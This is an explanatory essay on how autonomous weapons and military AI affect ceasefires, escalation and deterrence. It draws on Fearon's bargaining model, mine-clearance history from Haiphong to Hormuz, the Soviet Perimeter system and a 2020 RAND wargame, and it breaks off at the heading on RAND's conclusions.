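# Military AI and the ending of wars: escalation, ceasefires and the fear of renewed attack

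## Why wars stop, and what autonomous weapons change

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) both in weapons that choose their own targets after launch and in software that analyses intelligence and proposes targets to human staff. Erskine and Miller (2026) observe in *Computer says, “war”* that most scholars and officials who study these systems look at how armies use them in battle. They themselves study how AI might shape a government's decision to start a war. How wars end is a separate problem. A government that agrees to a ceasefire makes a promise about what its forces will do. If some of those forces are machines that cannot receive an order to stop, the government may be unable to keep its promise, and even if it can, the enemy may have no way of knowing that.

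A ceasefire is an agreement to stop fighting, for a time or indefinitely, without settling the dispute, though no definition is universally accepted. *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022), a handbook from the UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (DPPA), says such agreements usually include a start date, the area covered, the activities forbidden and permitted, and some means of checking compliance. It also warns that a party may use an early, provisional ceasefire to strengthen its military position. This concern is much older than AI, and political scientists have a fairly precise account of it.

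### The bargaining model

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever terms end the fighting. The political scientist James Fearon treated this as the central puzzle about war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asked what could stop two rational governments from reaching such a deal. His model is simple enough to give in full.

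Two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as territory, with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, fighting causes losses of a to A and b to B, in the same units. War is therefore worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers a settlement to war if its share is more than p − a, and B does if its own share is more than 1 − p − b, which means A's share must be less than p + b. Both states therefore prefer any settlement that gives A between p − a and p + b. The width of this bargaining range is a + b, the combined losses from fighting.

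Suppose A would win the territory with probability 0.6, and each side would suffer losses from fighting equal to 0.1 of the territory's value. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both would do better with any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the territory.

Fearon was writing about how wars begin, but the same arithmetic works on any day of a war if p is A's chance of winning from that day on and the costs are those still to come. His argument assumes that there is one true value of p, even if nobody knows it, that leaders do not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a sure share of the same average value, and that the sides can divide the stake. The third assumption looks doubtful for a holy city or a throne, but Fearon pointed out that states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain. Powell (2006) later argued that disputes over indivisible things are a form of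 the commitment problem described below.

So a deal exists. Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments might still miss it.

One obstacle is private information. Each government knows things about its own forces, plans and willingness to suffer that the other does not. Suppose A privately believes its chance of winning is 0.75, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. A will then insist on at least 0.65 and B will concede at most 0.6, so no settlement is acceptable to both. Both would gain by exchanging what they know, but each also wants a better deal and so has a motive to exaggerate its strength, which gives the other a reason to disbelieve it. Offering proof can also weaken a side, since a general who explains how he will win makes it less likely that he will. Fearon concluded that states may end up fighting to show what they could not credibly say. It seems to follow that this obstacle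 should shrink as a war goes on, because battles reveal a good deal about who is stronger.

The other reason, the commitment problem, may not shrink at all. Even when both sides agree about the odds, a deal can fail because one side expects the other to gain the power or the motive to break it later.

Suppose, in the same example, that A expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.6 to 0.4 once the fighting stops, because B will use the quiet to dig in, train and rearm. The bargaining range will then shift from between 0.5 and 0.7 to between 0.3 and 0.5. The two ranges share only 0.5, where A gains nothing over fighting on today and B will gain nothing over fighting later. A settlement that gives A 0.6, the middle of the old range, suits both sides today. After the shift, it leaves B with 0.4, when a new war would be worth 0.5 to B. B can then credibly threaten that war, and A, for whom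 fighting will be worth only 0.3, will make concessions until it holds little more than 0.3. A can foresee this, and fighting on is worth 0.5 today, so A fights on, although both sides would have preferred a permanent split at 0.6.

A large concession at the start may not be enough for B to keep A from going to war. Fearon tested this with a version of the model that runs over many periods, in which each side values a share in the next period at a fraction δ of the same share in this one. With the cost of war still at a tenth of the total stake, B's best offer gives A everything in the first period and 0.3 in every period after that. Averaged over time, this is worth (1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 0.3 to A, or 1 − 0.7δ, while war is worth 0.5. The offer is therefore too small whenever δ is above 5/7, or about 0.71. At δ = 0.9, it is worth only 0.37. If the balance of power shifts within weeks, the first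 period is short and δ is close to 1, so B has hardly any time in which to compensate A.

In Fearon's account, A fears the peace it will have to accept once B is stronger, even if no second war follows. Governments at war usually describe a simpler fear, that the enemy will rearm and attack again. The two fears are related, because B's threat of attack forces A's concessions, and B may well attack if A refuses or misjudges the threat. Fearon also noted that the side that expects to grow stronger can remove the other's reason to fight by limiting or giving away the sources of its new strength. This works only if the other side can see that it has done so.

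*War Is in the Error Term* accepts that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but argues that they are not sufficient, and that whether any particular war breaks out is close to a coin toss. Fearon's model is best read as a list of what can block a deal, and it does not predict when one will fail.

### What made past ceasefires last

A ceasefire's terms may help it last even if promises alone cannot. The best-known evidence comes from the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna, who studied 48 ceasefires in wars between states that ended from 1946 to 1997. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), she estimated how the terms of an agreement affected the risk of renewed war, controlling for factors such as how decisive the victory was, how deadly the war was and the balance of capabilities. Peace tended to last longer under stronger agreements. Her explanation closely matches the model. She argues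 that good terms make attacking less worthwhile, reduce uncertainty about the other side's intentions and keep accidents from escalating into battles.

Charap, Haberman and colleagues (2025) reviewed this literature for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*. In Fortna's cases, peace almost always lasted where a demilitarised zone kept troops at least 2 km apart, as after the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, and it broke down in every case with only a partial zone. After the 1965 ceasefire between India and Pakistan, troops in some places were less than 30 yards apart, and fighting resumed. Joint commissions, where officers or officials from both sides settle disputes, were also associated with lasting peace. Continued mediation by outsiders was associated with a higher risk of war, perhaps because mediators stay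 where the trouble is worst.

The wording of an agreement also seems to matter. A line marked precisely on a map makes it harder for either side to creep forward, whereas vague texts such as the Minsk agreements for eastern Ukraine leave room for conflicting interpretations. Neutral monitors also help, because a government can point to their findings when they confirm its complaint, instead of shooting back. Pressure from a great power can produce a ceasefire, but the pressure tends to fade, and then the side that never liked the terms has no reason to keep them.

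Charap and colleagues acknowledge that scholars disagree about these findings. A later team expanded Fortna's data to 188 ceasefires, covering 1914 to 2001, and found that on-site verification and aerial surveillance affected how long peace lasted, but the overall strength of an agreement did not. Two other researchers, using Fortna's own cases, concluded that no design can hold back a government that believes a new war would bring it better terms. Governments already set on peace may also be the ones that sign strong agreements, in which case the agreements reflect that intention rather than cause the peace to last. The evidence for particular measures, above all separation and inspection, looks firmer to me than the evidence for "strong agreements" in general.

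All of this evidence also comes from wars that ended before armed drones were common. Charap and colleagues warn that the 2 km figure does not account for long-range strike weapons and uncrewed aircraft, and that a zone in Ukraine might have to be much wider.

### Escalation, deterrence and the audience at home

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is deliberate when a government intends it, for instance by bombing a capital to force a surrender. It is inadvertent when a government intends the act but does not realize that it crosses a line for the enemy, as when an air force strikes a radar station without knowing that the station also gives warning of nuclear attack. It is accidental when nobody intended the act, such as when a missile goes astray. The damage can look the same to the victim in each case. Charap and colleagues note that after a war, when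 neither side trusts the other, small incidents can escalate quickly and a government can mistake an accident for aggression.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the adversary expect that it will fail or do them more harm than good. Every deterrent threat also includes a promise, called assurance, not to strike if the adversary holds back. A state that expects to be struck either way has no reason to hold back. A ceasefire therefore depends as much on assurance as on the threat, though discussions of deterrence tend to focus on the threat. A government can give this assurance only for weapons it controls.

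Leaders also bargain in front of their own publics. An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public threat or claim. Audience costs can help keep a peace, since a leader who has publicly signed a formal agreement may lose support for breaking it. They can also make a war harder to end, because a president who has announced total victory will find it hard to accept terms that look like a draw, whatever his generals advise.

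### Which weapons count as autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), defines autonomous weapons as weapons that, after activation, can choose and attack targets with no more human involvement. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors and software trigger a strike when something in the surroundings matches a stored description, called the target profile. Davison explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the person who activates the weapon does not know exactly whom or what it will hit, or when and where. A weapon can meet this definition without using AI. One example is a sea mine that explodes when a passing ship trips its sensor, a type navies have laid for generations.

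The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, was first issued in 2012 and also defines them broadly. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) uses a common three-way division: a human "in the loop" selects the targets, a human "on the loop" can override a machine that selects them, and with a human "out of the loop" the machine acts alone. The directive covers the last two. The power to override may be of little use in practice, because a fast enough engagement is over before a person can react.

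A remotely piloted drone, however sophisticated, falls outside both definitions as long as a person picks the target over a radio or cable link. Loitering munitions, armed drones that wait over an area before diving on a target, are harder to classify. Some may need an operator's approval for each strike and others may select targets without one, and the two kinds can look identical from the ground.

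Decision-support systems analyse data and propose targets or actions, which a human approves or rejects. Erskine and Miller stress that people still make the final decision, but they also describe automation bias, the tendency to trust and follow what a computer produces. When a war is ending, a commander can stop further strikes proposed by such a system by telling staff not to approve them. This doesn't work for an autonomous weapon already in the field, because it has no staff approving its strikes.

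### What autonomy does to the bargain

The most common argument is that replacing soldiers with machines reduces an attacker's casualties and so makes an offensive war politically easier to wage. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They expect more small conflicts between states of similar strength, any of which might grow, and less protest at home when a strong state attacks a weak one. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military AI, made a related point about how wars end in an interview with 80,000 Hours: politically, "people will have to suffer and die for wars to end".

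In Fearon's model, cutting each side's cost of war from 0.1 to 0.02 shrinks the bargaining range in the example from 0.5–0.7 to 0.58–0.62. It also worsens the commitment problem, because the old and new ranges stop overlapping once A's expected loss of strength reaches a + b, the sum of the two sides' costs. A fall of 0.04 in A's chance of winning is now enough, down from 0.2 with the original costs. Lower costs therefore make peace more fragile, because small changes in the balance of power give one side a reason to reopen the deal.

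The premise is open to some doubt, though, because the costs in the model include money, wrecked cities and dead civilians as well as soldiers. Drones have played a major part in the war between Russia and Ukraine, yet Charap and colleagues put the war's casualties in the hundreds of thousands. The argument is more convincing for a strong state that attacks from a distance than for two armies that can strike each other's towns.

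Speed and surprise affect another part of the model, the advantage of striking first. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7 if it struck first but only 0.5 if it struck second. A settlement must give A at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to keep A from attacking, and at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 to keep B from attacking, so the range of settlements that prevent an attack shrinks to a single point. Sauer, in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, writes that small, stealthy or swarming systems are hard to detect and defend against, which might create an advantage of this sort. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own. He argued that leaders did not reason that way even in July 1914, and thought it more likely that such advantages narrow the range and make other obstacles harder to overcome.

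Autonomy also adds ways for fighting to spread without anyone deciding that it should. Scharre compares the danger to a "flash crash", in which trading programs drive a market down faster than people can step in, and asks whether interacting weapons could produce a "flash war". Sauer argues that nobody could test in advance how two adversaries' systems will behave when they meet, since neither side has the other's software. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) adds the risk that systems will be unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings. These arguments rest on analogy and on how software fails, so they establish that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

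The most direct change for a ceasefire may be the loss of the link between weapon and operator. Militaries have good reasons to do without it, which Sauer lists. An enemy can jam or capture the link, it can give away the weapon's position, and it adds delay. But an order to stop would have to travel over that same link. Without it, there may be no recall (the ability to cancel an attack or disable a weapon after it is launched or laid) unless the designers built in a timer or some other way for the weapon to shut itself down.

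In any war fought with autonomous weapons, the first question is therefore whether the side that agreed to stop can make its machines stop. That depends on engineering as much as on good faith, so a government may sincerely promise more than it can deliver.

Autonomous weapons make a ceasefire harder to verify. Inspectors can count tanks and measure how far back the guns are, but they cannot tell from the outside of a drone whether it will wait for an operator, or whether a recent software update changed what it will attack. An attack after the ceasefire then raises the problem of attribution, which means establishing who carried it out and whether anyone ordered it. A government that ordered the attack can blame a malfunction, and one whose weapon did malfunction may not be believed.

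Leaders may tell the public something different from what they know or concede in private. In Fearon's account, governments have strong reasons to overstate their strength to the enemy, and audience costs give leaders a reason to overstate their success at home. A leader who claims perfect control over autonomous weapons reassures voters but also makes any later stray attack look deliberate.

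## Sea mines that stayed live after the war

A sea mine can sink a ship long after the government that laid it has agreed to stop fighting, because a ceasefire does not change how its fuse works. Sea mines are among the oldest weapons that attack without a human decision, so navies and diplomats have had more than a century to work out how a state can stop a weapon it no longer controls.

### The rules of 1907

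Governments meeting at The Hague in 1907 agreed to limit automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship strikes them, but conceded that they could not ban them. The Office of the Historian at the US State Department has published the text of the agreement, Hague Convention VIII.

Article I requires an unanchored mine to become harmless within one hour after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed. A navy therefore has to build into each weapon a shut-off that works without any signal from shore. But a mine that stays on its mooring can remain live for years without breaching Article I.

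Article III sets a weaker duty for those mines. It requires governments at war to "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time, which it does not define. If they stop watching a minefield, they must tell shipowners and other governments where the danger zones are, but only once military needs permit.

Article V requires each power to do its utmost, when the war ends, to remove the mines it laid. For anchored mines off the enemy's coast, the power that laid them must instead tell the enemy where they are, and each side then clears its own waters. This keeps foreign warships out of a former enemy's harbours, but the lives of minesweeping crews then depend on charts drawn up by the other side.

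The convention has large gaps. Under Article VI, a power whose mines did not yet meet the standard only had to convert them "as soon as possible". Under Article VII, the rules bind no one unless every government in the war is a party. Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, a list kept by the Dutch government, shows signatures but no ratifications for Argentina, Bolivia and Chile. A later legal study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, concludes that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. It also finds that the text does not cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism or noise rather than to contact. But the study credits the convention with shaping customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through general practice.

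### Haiphong, 1973

In May 1972, nine American aircraft dropped 36 mines, each weighing 1,000 pounds, into the approaches to Haiphong. All of North Vietnam's fuel and most of its imported war material came through the port (Naval History and Heritage Command, *U.S. Mining and Mine Clearance in North Vietnam*). The pilots had circled their carrier so that the mines would fall while President Nixon was announcing them on live television (Navy Times, *Inside America's daring plan to mine Haiphong Harbor*, 2020). For the rest of the year, 27 merchant ships from the Soviet bloc and China stayed in harbour rather than risk the channel.

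By the end of the campaign, the Americans had laid more than 11,000 mines and smaller "destructors", some in only three feet of water, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in Vietnam*. On 27 January 1973, a protocol to the Paris peace agreement committed the United States to neutralising them. The US Navy called the work Operation End Sweep. The 1907 convention would have left the sweeping to North Vietnam if these had been anchored contact mines.

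The Navy had prepared for this by choosing mines that magnetic sweeping could clear and setting them to explode or go dead after a fixed period. Once the mines were laid, the United States could not shorten that period, so clearing them any sooner required sweeping.

Time reported as the task force gathered that most of the mines lay on the seabed, where a ship's noise or magnetism would set them off. To sweep such a mine, a crew imitates a ship from a safe distance. Helicopters flew below 100 feet for about two hours at a time, towing sleds that trailed electrodes, or magnetised pipes, back and forth over the same strip of water. Helicopters did the work because the destructors were very sensitive and the water was mostly less than 30 feet deep. Sending in ships would have been "suicidal", according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Mine Countermeasures* (1975).

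Once the timers had run out, the crews flew shorter sweeps to check or demonstrate that a channel was safe. The two official histories do not say how many mines were still live when the sweepers arrived. The U.S. Marine Corps records that by 26 June the mines in the northern channels had exploded or gone inert. The timers probably neutralized many of them.

Hanoi had no way to inspect a timer on the seabed, so the Americans sailed a ship through the Haiphong channel as proof. They filled an old tank landing ship, the *Washtenaw County*, with polyurethane foam to keep it afloat, and a volunteer crew made eight passages in early April. NAVSEA's *Foam "Sink-Proofing" of LST for Test of Haiphong Minesweeping*, a report from the US Navy's ship engineers, describes the vessel as a "guinea pig". The passages were more convincing than a written assurance because the Americans would have risked their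 own sailors if they had been lying or had miscounted.

### Clearance as leverage

Washington also used the mine clearing as leverage. On 28 February, days after the helicopters had arrived off Haiphong, the American commander in the Pacific ordered the ships away because Hanoi had delayed the release of American prisoners. Sweeping resumed on 7 March. A lack of equipment does not explain the pause, since a White House memorandum of 2 March, released as the CIA's *Mine Clearing in North Vietnam* (1973), reports that within the past week the United States had gained the ability to clear three ports at once. North Vietnam's negotiators, in turn, wanted the clearing finished by 28 March and hinted that the release of prisoners might otherwise run into trouble.

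The second halt lasted much longer. The task force withdrew on 17 April without telling the North Vietnamese and did not resume work until 18 June. The U.S. Marine Corps attributes this halt to the prisoners as well, whereas the Naval History and Heritage Command attributes it to Hanoi's failure to carry out its obligations under the Paris agreement. The Navy's account is more plausible, since the return of American prisoners had ended in early April. It also matches the public position of the Pentagon and the State Department at the time, which justified the suspension by citing North Vietnam's violations, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *U.S. Breaks Pact, Halts Mine-Sweep, Recalls Delegate*.

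The sweepers had finished the main Haiphong channel by 13 April, four days before they left. The American admiral did not tell Hanoi that clearance was complete until 20 June, two days after work resumed and after four more passages by the foam-filled ship. So for two months, part of what the United States withheld was probably just its assurance that the channel was safe. Hanoi could have sent ships through without that assurance, at its own risk.

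The two governments haggled over the timetable in private. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a meeting in Paris between Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and Le Duc Tho, North Vietnam's chief negotiator. Kissinger offered to restart minesweeping within 5 days and finish in 30, which he called the only commitment the Navy could make. Tho asked for 25. Kissinger replied that he would have to check with Washington: "There is no sense in promising something I might not be able to deliver." The final terms allowed a total of 35 days, and the task force left on 18 July, 30 days after it had resumed. A last disagreement kept it from sweeping the ports of Thanh Hoa and Dong Hoi and several small coastal minefields.

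End Sweep took place under unusually good conditions. The Americans were clearing their own mines, knew the types and timer settings, and were not under fire. They still needed 45 helicopters and more than 5,000 people for nearly six months, and two helicopters crashed while towing. Rear Admiral Brian McCauley, who commanded the task force, warned in his report against drawing general conclusions about mine warfare from the operation, because future minefields could be far harder to clear.

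### At most one in a thousand

The United States chose its timers in 1972 for its own convenience. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), a land mine treaty published by the UN Mine Action Service, set a numerical standard for such timers. The standard covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. It also covers mines laid by hand, unless they lie inside a fenced and marked area that soldiers monitor, so a government can still use long-lived mines if it keeps people there to guard them.

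Each scattered mine needs two mechanisms. The first destroys the mine, and no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. The second is a back-up that makes the mine inoperable when a component, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still function after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines and all of them activate, the treaty allows up to 1,000 to have failed to self-destruct after 30 days, but no more than 10 to still work after 120 days. If 1,000 do fail to self-destruct, the back-up must disable at least 990 of them. An engineer cannot show that the mines meet the 120-day limit by testing the two mechanisms separately and multiplying their failure rates, because one fault, such as damage on landing, might break both mechanisms.

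Even mines that meet the standard would cause trouble during a ceasefire. If the ceasefire begins the day after the army scatters its mines, about 9,000 of them will explode over the next month, and troops on the other side might mistake some of the explosions for shelling. After four months, up to 1,000 unexploded mines may remain on the ground. Ten of them may be live, and because deminers cannot tell which, they have to treat all 1,000 as live.

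Good records would help with both problems. Under the protocol, armies must record the area where they scatter mines, the number and type of mines, when they laid them and when the mines will self-destruct. Once active hostilities end, each side must give the other and the UN its information about mines in areas it no longer controls. However, while either side's troops are still on the other's territory, as they are under many ceasefires, both sides may withhold these records for security reasons.

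The standard is also limited. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need comparable mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and states could defer compliance for older anti-personnel mines for up to nine years. The protocol also excludes anti-ship mines at sea, so no comparable numerical limit applied in the next major case.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran soon closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. Statements from both sides indicate that Iran laid mines there. Washington accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards of laying them, and in April the Guards told ships to sail around Larak Island to avoid mines, according to The National's *US says it began setting conditions for 'mine-clearing' mission* (2026).

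Reopening the strait was a condition of the ceasefire that began in early April, as Dawn noted in *US military has begun operation to clear Hormuz of mines*. Iran may have been unable to comply. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, in *미 군함, 기뢰 제거 위해 호르무즈 첫 진입*, cited a New York Times report that Iran wanted to let more ships through but could not locate all the mines it had laid, some of which could drift. US officials said Iran had scattered the mines almost at random, so even the safe route on its published chart was limited.

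If this is right, Iran agreed to a ceasefire and then could not carry out one of its terms because it had lost track of its own mines. It would also have been unable to report the positions of anchored mines, as Article V of the 1907 convention requires. But some of the evidence comes from US officials speaking during the conflict. Iran also wanted to control the strait and charge tolls, so it had reason to keep traffic low, and lost mines would have been a convenient excuse. Shipowners could not tell whether Iran was unable or unwilling to open the strait.

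The United States and Iran also disagreed about who should clear the mines. On 11 April, the US military announced that two destroyers had passed through the strait to begin preparing for clearance, but Iran denied that they had crossed. In June, the two countries signed a framework agreement to end the war and reopen the strait, according to Dominican Republic Post's *How minesweeping in the Strait of Hormuz works* (2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, then rejected a French offer to help with the mines and claimed that the agreement reserved the task for Iran alone, according to Iranian state media in Press TV's *Only Iran can demine Hormuz Strait under MoU with US* (2026). American forces evidently did not act on his claim, since by their own account they spent the following months quietly clearing the shipping lanes.

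American officials were more cautious in private than in public. In April, the Pentagon told members of Congress in a classified briefing that clearing the mines would probably take six months, according to an Associated Press report in Hindustan Times, *US clearing Iranian mines from Strait of Hormuz to get traffic moving*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not deny the estimate when reporters asked about it, but he declined to give a timeline. On 25 August, President Trump announced that the Navy had removed or detonated all mines in the strait's international waters. Two days later, Admiral Brad Cooper, the regional commander, claimed only that his forces had cleared the established shipping lanes. That same day, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships, warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near those lanes, as Schuler (2026) reported in *U.S. Military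 Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz*.

Shipping remained far below its usual level. The US military reported helping 37 ships through the strait over 25 and 26 August, against a 2025 average of about 138 transits a day. Mines were only one reason, since an unidentified projectile hit a tanker on 25 August. But Emma Salisbury, a naval scholar quoted in the Hindustan Times report, had predicted in April that declaring the strait clear might not be enough, because even after a thorough sweep Iran could announce that the Americans had missed some mines.

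At Haiphong, the navy that had laid the mines also certified that they were gone, and it sailed one of its own ships through the area. In Hormuz, Iran had laid the mines, but its enemy certified that they were gone. Shipowners might put more trust in a joint clearing project that Iran and Oman were planning in August, because Iran would find it harder to dispute a result it had helped to produce.

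### How far the comparison with AI weapons goes

Much of the law on mines could carry over to autonomous weapons. The one-hour rule of 1907 runs from the moment the operator loses control, and a designer could give an armed drone a similar timer that runs from its last radio contact. Unlike with a mine's timer, however, an enemy could disarm the drones by jamming the radio for long enough. A timer that starts at launch avoids this problem, but the army must then decide in advance how long it will need the weapon, as the US Navy did in 1972.

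States could also require a record of each weapon's type, location and shut-off time, and make the side that deployed it responsible for disarming it. This may be easier in some respects than disarming mines. A drone with a working receiver can be ordered to stop, unlike the mines at Haiphong, and a drone that stays in the air soon runs out of power.

Sea mines are a weaker comparison for weapons that move or search for targets. A bottom mine usually stays where the navy recorded it, so ships can avoid that area. A drone that lands to wait for targets may save its battery for days and then take off. If it can fly 20 km, the danger area around its recorded landing place covers more than 1,200 square kilometres.

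Sweeping would be harder too. The helicopter crews at Haiphong could set off a mine with an electric current because they knew what its sensor responded to. A drone that recognises vehicles with a camera and trained software might ignore a decoy, and a clearance team that had never seen the software would not know what the decoy should look like. The side that deployed the drone could tell them, but that would reveal how to fool every other drone of that type.

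## Automatic retaliation and the RAND wargame of 2020

Mines that a navy cannot switch off are a problem when the war ends, but a weapon that nobody can call off may help a government deter an attack. If retaliation depended on its leaders' decision, an attacker might hope that they would lose their nerve, or that the first missiles would kill them before they gave the order.

### Threats and assurances

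The economist Thomas Schelling, whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) shaped much of deterrence theory, saw that some threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would hurt the side that made them. Once an enemy has destroyed a country's cities, firing back saves nobody and may bring more missiles. An attacker who foresees this may gamble that the country won't fire back. The defender can make its threat more believable by giving up some of its choice beforehand. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks 2023) gives the example of the brigade that the United States sent to West Berlin in 1961. Soviet invaders would have had to fight American soldiers, and Washington could then hardly have stayed out of the war. A weapon that retaliates automatically leaves a government even less choice.

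Automation also weakens the assurance that Schelling insisted must accompany every threat. A leader who receives an ambiguous warning can wait for more information, but an automated system fires whenever its sensors register the programmed conditions, whatever caused them.

An adversary has more reason to strike the machine first if it fears the machine will fire by mistake, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the adversary would gain 1 from a surprise attack that disabled the machine, but would lose 10 if the machine retaliated. If it trusts the machine never to fire by mistake, it expects to lose nothing by holding back, so it will attack only if it puts its chance of disabling the machine above 10/11, or about 91%. If it sees a 10% risk that the machine will fire during a crisis even if nobody attacks, it expects to lose 1 on average by holding back, and it will attack at any chance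 above about 82%. If it puts that risk at 50%, the threshold falls to about 45%.

Sacks applies similar reasoning to a naval blockade by autonomous weapons that fire on any foreign vessel within a set distance. The outcome depends on whether the weapons work reliably and whether the approaching fleet knows that they do. He considers the blockade most stable when both are true, because each side then knows where the line is and what will happen to a ship that crosses it. If the weapons are unreliable but the enemy believes in them, the defender is bluffing. If they are reliable but the enemy doubts it, the enemy may sail on and lose ships. If they are unreliable and the enemy doesn't know what to expect, neither side can predict what will happen. As in Fearon's model, the problem comes from private information, and Sacks notes that Washington and Beijing both keep the development and testing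 of such weapons secret.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The best-known attempt at automatic retaliation is Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, which Soviet engineers devised in the 1970s to launch nuclear missiles even if an American strike had killed the country's leaders. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a few insiders. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) draws on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details.

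In Blair's account, the general staff, the highest Soviet military body, had to switch the system on by sending part of the launch codes to a special radio station in the Moscow military district. Electronic devices then monitored whether the station had lost contact with the general staff and whether nuclear weapons had exploded nearby. If both had happened, the system assembled a launch order with codes and transmitted it through a buried antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away. Rockets at those sites recorded the order and launched automatically. During a flight of about 30 minutes, they passed over the missile fields and broadcast the order directly to the missiles, which could fire without any action by local crews.

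The Soviets tested this chain on 13 November 1984. A communications rocket launched from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and headed for Kamchatka in the far east. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, but the test seemed unremarkable at the time.

The decision to switch the system on therefore stayed with people. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, likewise writes that the leadership activated it after detecting possible incoming missiles. For the later steps, Blair mentions only a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures". He does not say whether its members could have refused. If they could, Perimeter was closer to an order left in advance with a few trusted officers than to a machine that nobody could stop. The United States had a similar arrangement. According to Blair, from the 1950s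 until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders were authorized to order nuclear retaliation themselves if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

Perimeter would also have been hard to reconcile with a ceasefire. The system could not have distinguished a dead general staff from one that was alive but cut off, perhaps while its government was negotiating an end to the war. The break in communications that brought the system closer to launching might also have blocked an order to stand down.

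The Soviet government kept this secret, and Blair published the first details only in 1993. An American president who had never heard of Perimeter could not take it into account before ordering an attack. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr Strangelove*, in which a Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter an attack because it was kept secret.

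The secrecy makes more sense if Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet side itself. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reports that Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who had served on the Soviet general staff, told *Wired* that the system came into service in 1985. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a passage from the same *Wired* article in which Yarynich and another Russian source, Zheleznyakov, said that its designers intended this restraint. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait when a warning might be false. On this account, Perimeter made the Americans safer from a mistaken Soviet launch, although they were not told this. But the account rests on the later recollections of insiders, who had some reason to present the system favorably.

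War on the Rocks (2022) suggests that autonomy could give leaders the same confidence in another way. Uncrewed submarines and aircraft that can stay out for long periods without a radio link would be harder to destroy in a first strike, so a government would have less reason to launch early for fear of losing its whole arsenal. However, the government could not recall such craft.

A machine with full control of a nuclear arsenal still looks unlikely. Several nuclear powers have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) describes a RAND paper that also called AI-run doomsday machines improbable. The paper's main concern was that AI would encourage people to take catastrophic risks.

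### RAND's game

Governments are more willing to give machines control of conventional weapons. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and eight colleagues at RAND, used a wargame to explore how this might change a crisis. In a wargame, people act as governments or commanders in an invented conflict and respond to one another's moves. In Wong's account of the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it. All four countries had AI and autonomous weapons.

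The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, published a summary of the game in December 2020. China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. This had little effect because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend much on Laoshi. American and Japanese warships then set their missile defences to work fully autonomously and held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. China watched the exercise but did not intervene.

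China next sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, on the advice of its AI. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and used AI and drones launched from ships to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.

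Up to this point nobody had died. The allies now decided that China had gone too far and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard. China replied with an all-out missile attack on the allied fleets near the Senkakus, causing damage and casualties despite the missile defences. The fleets withdrew out of range and China declared victory. When play stopped, the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

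The game therefore ended with one side claiming to have won and the other planning to go on. Nobody negotiated a ceasefire, so the game offers no direct evidence on whether one would have held.

### What RAND concluded

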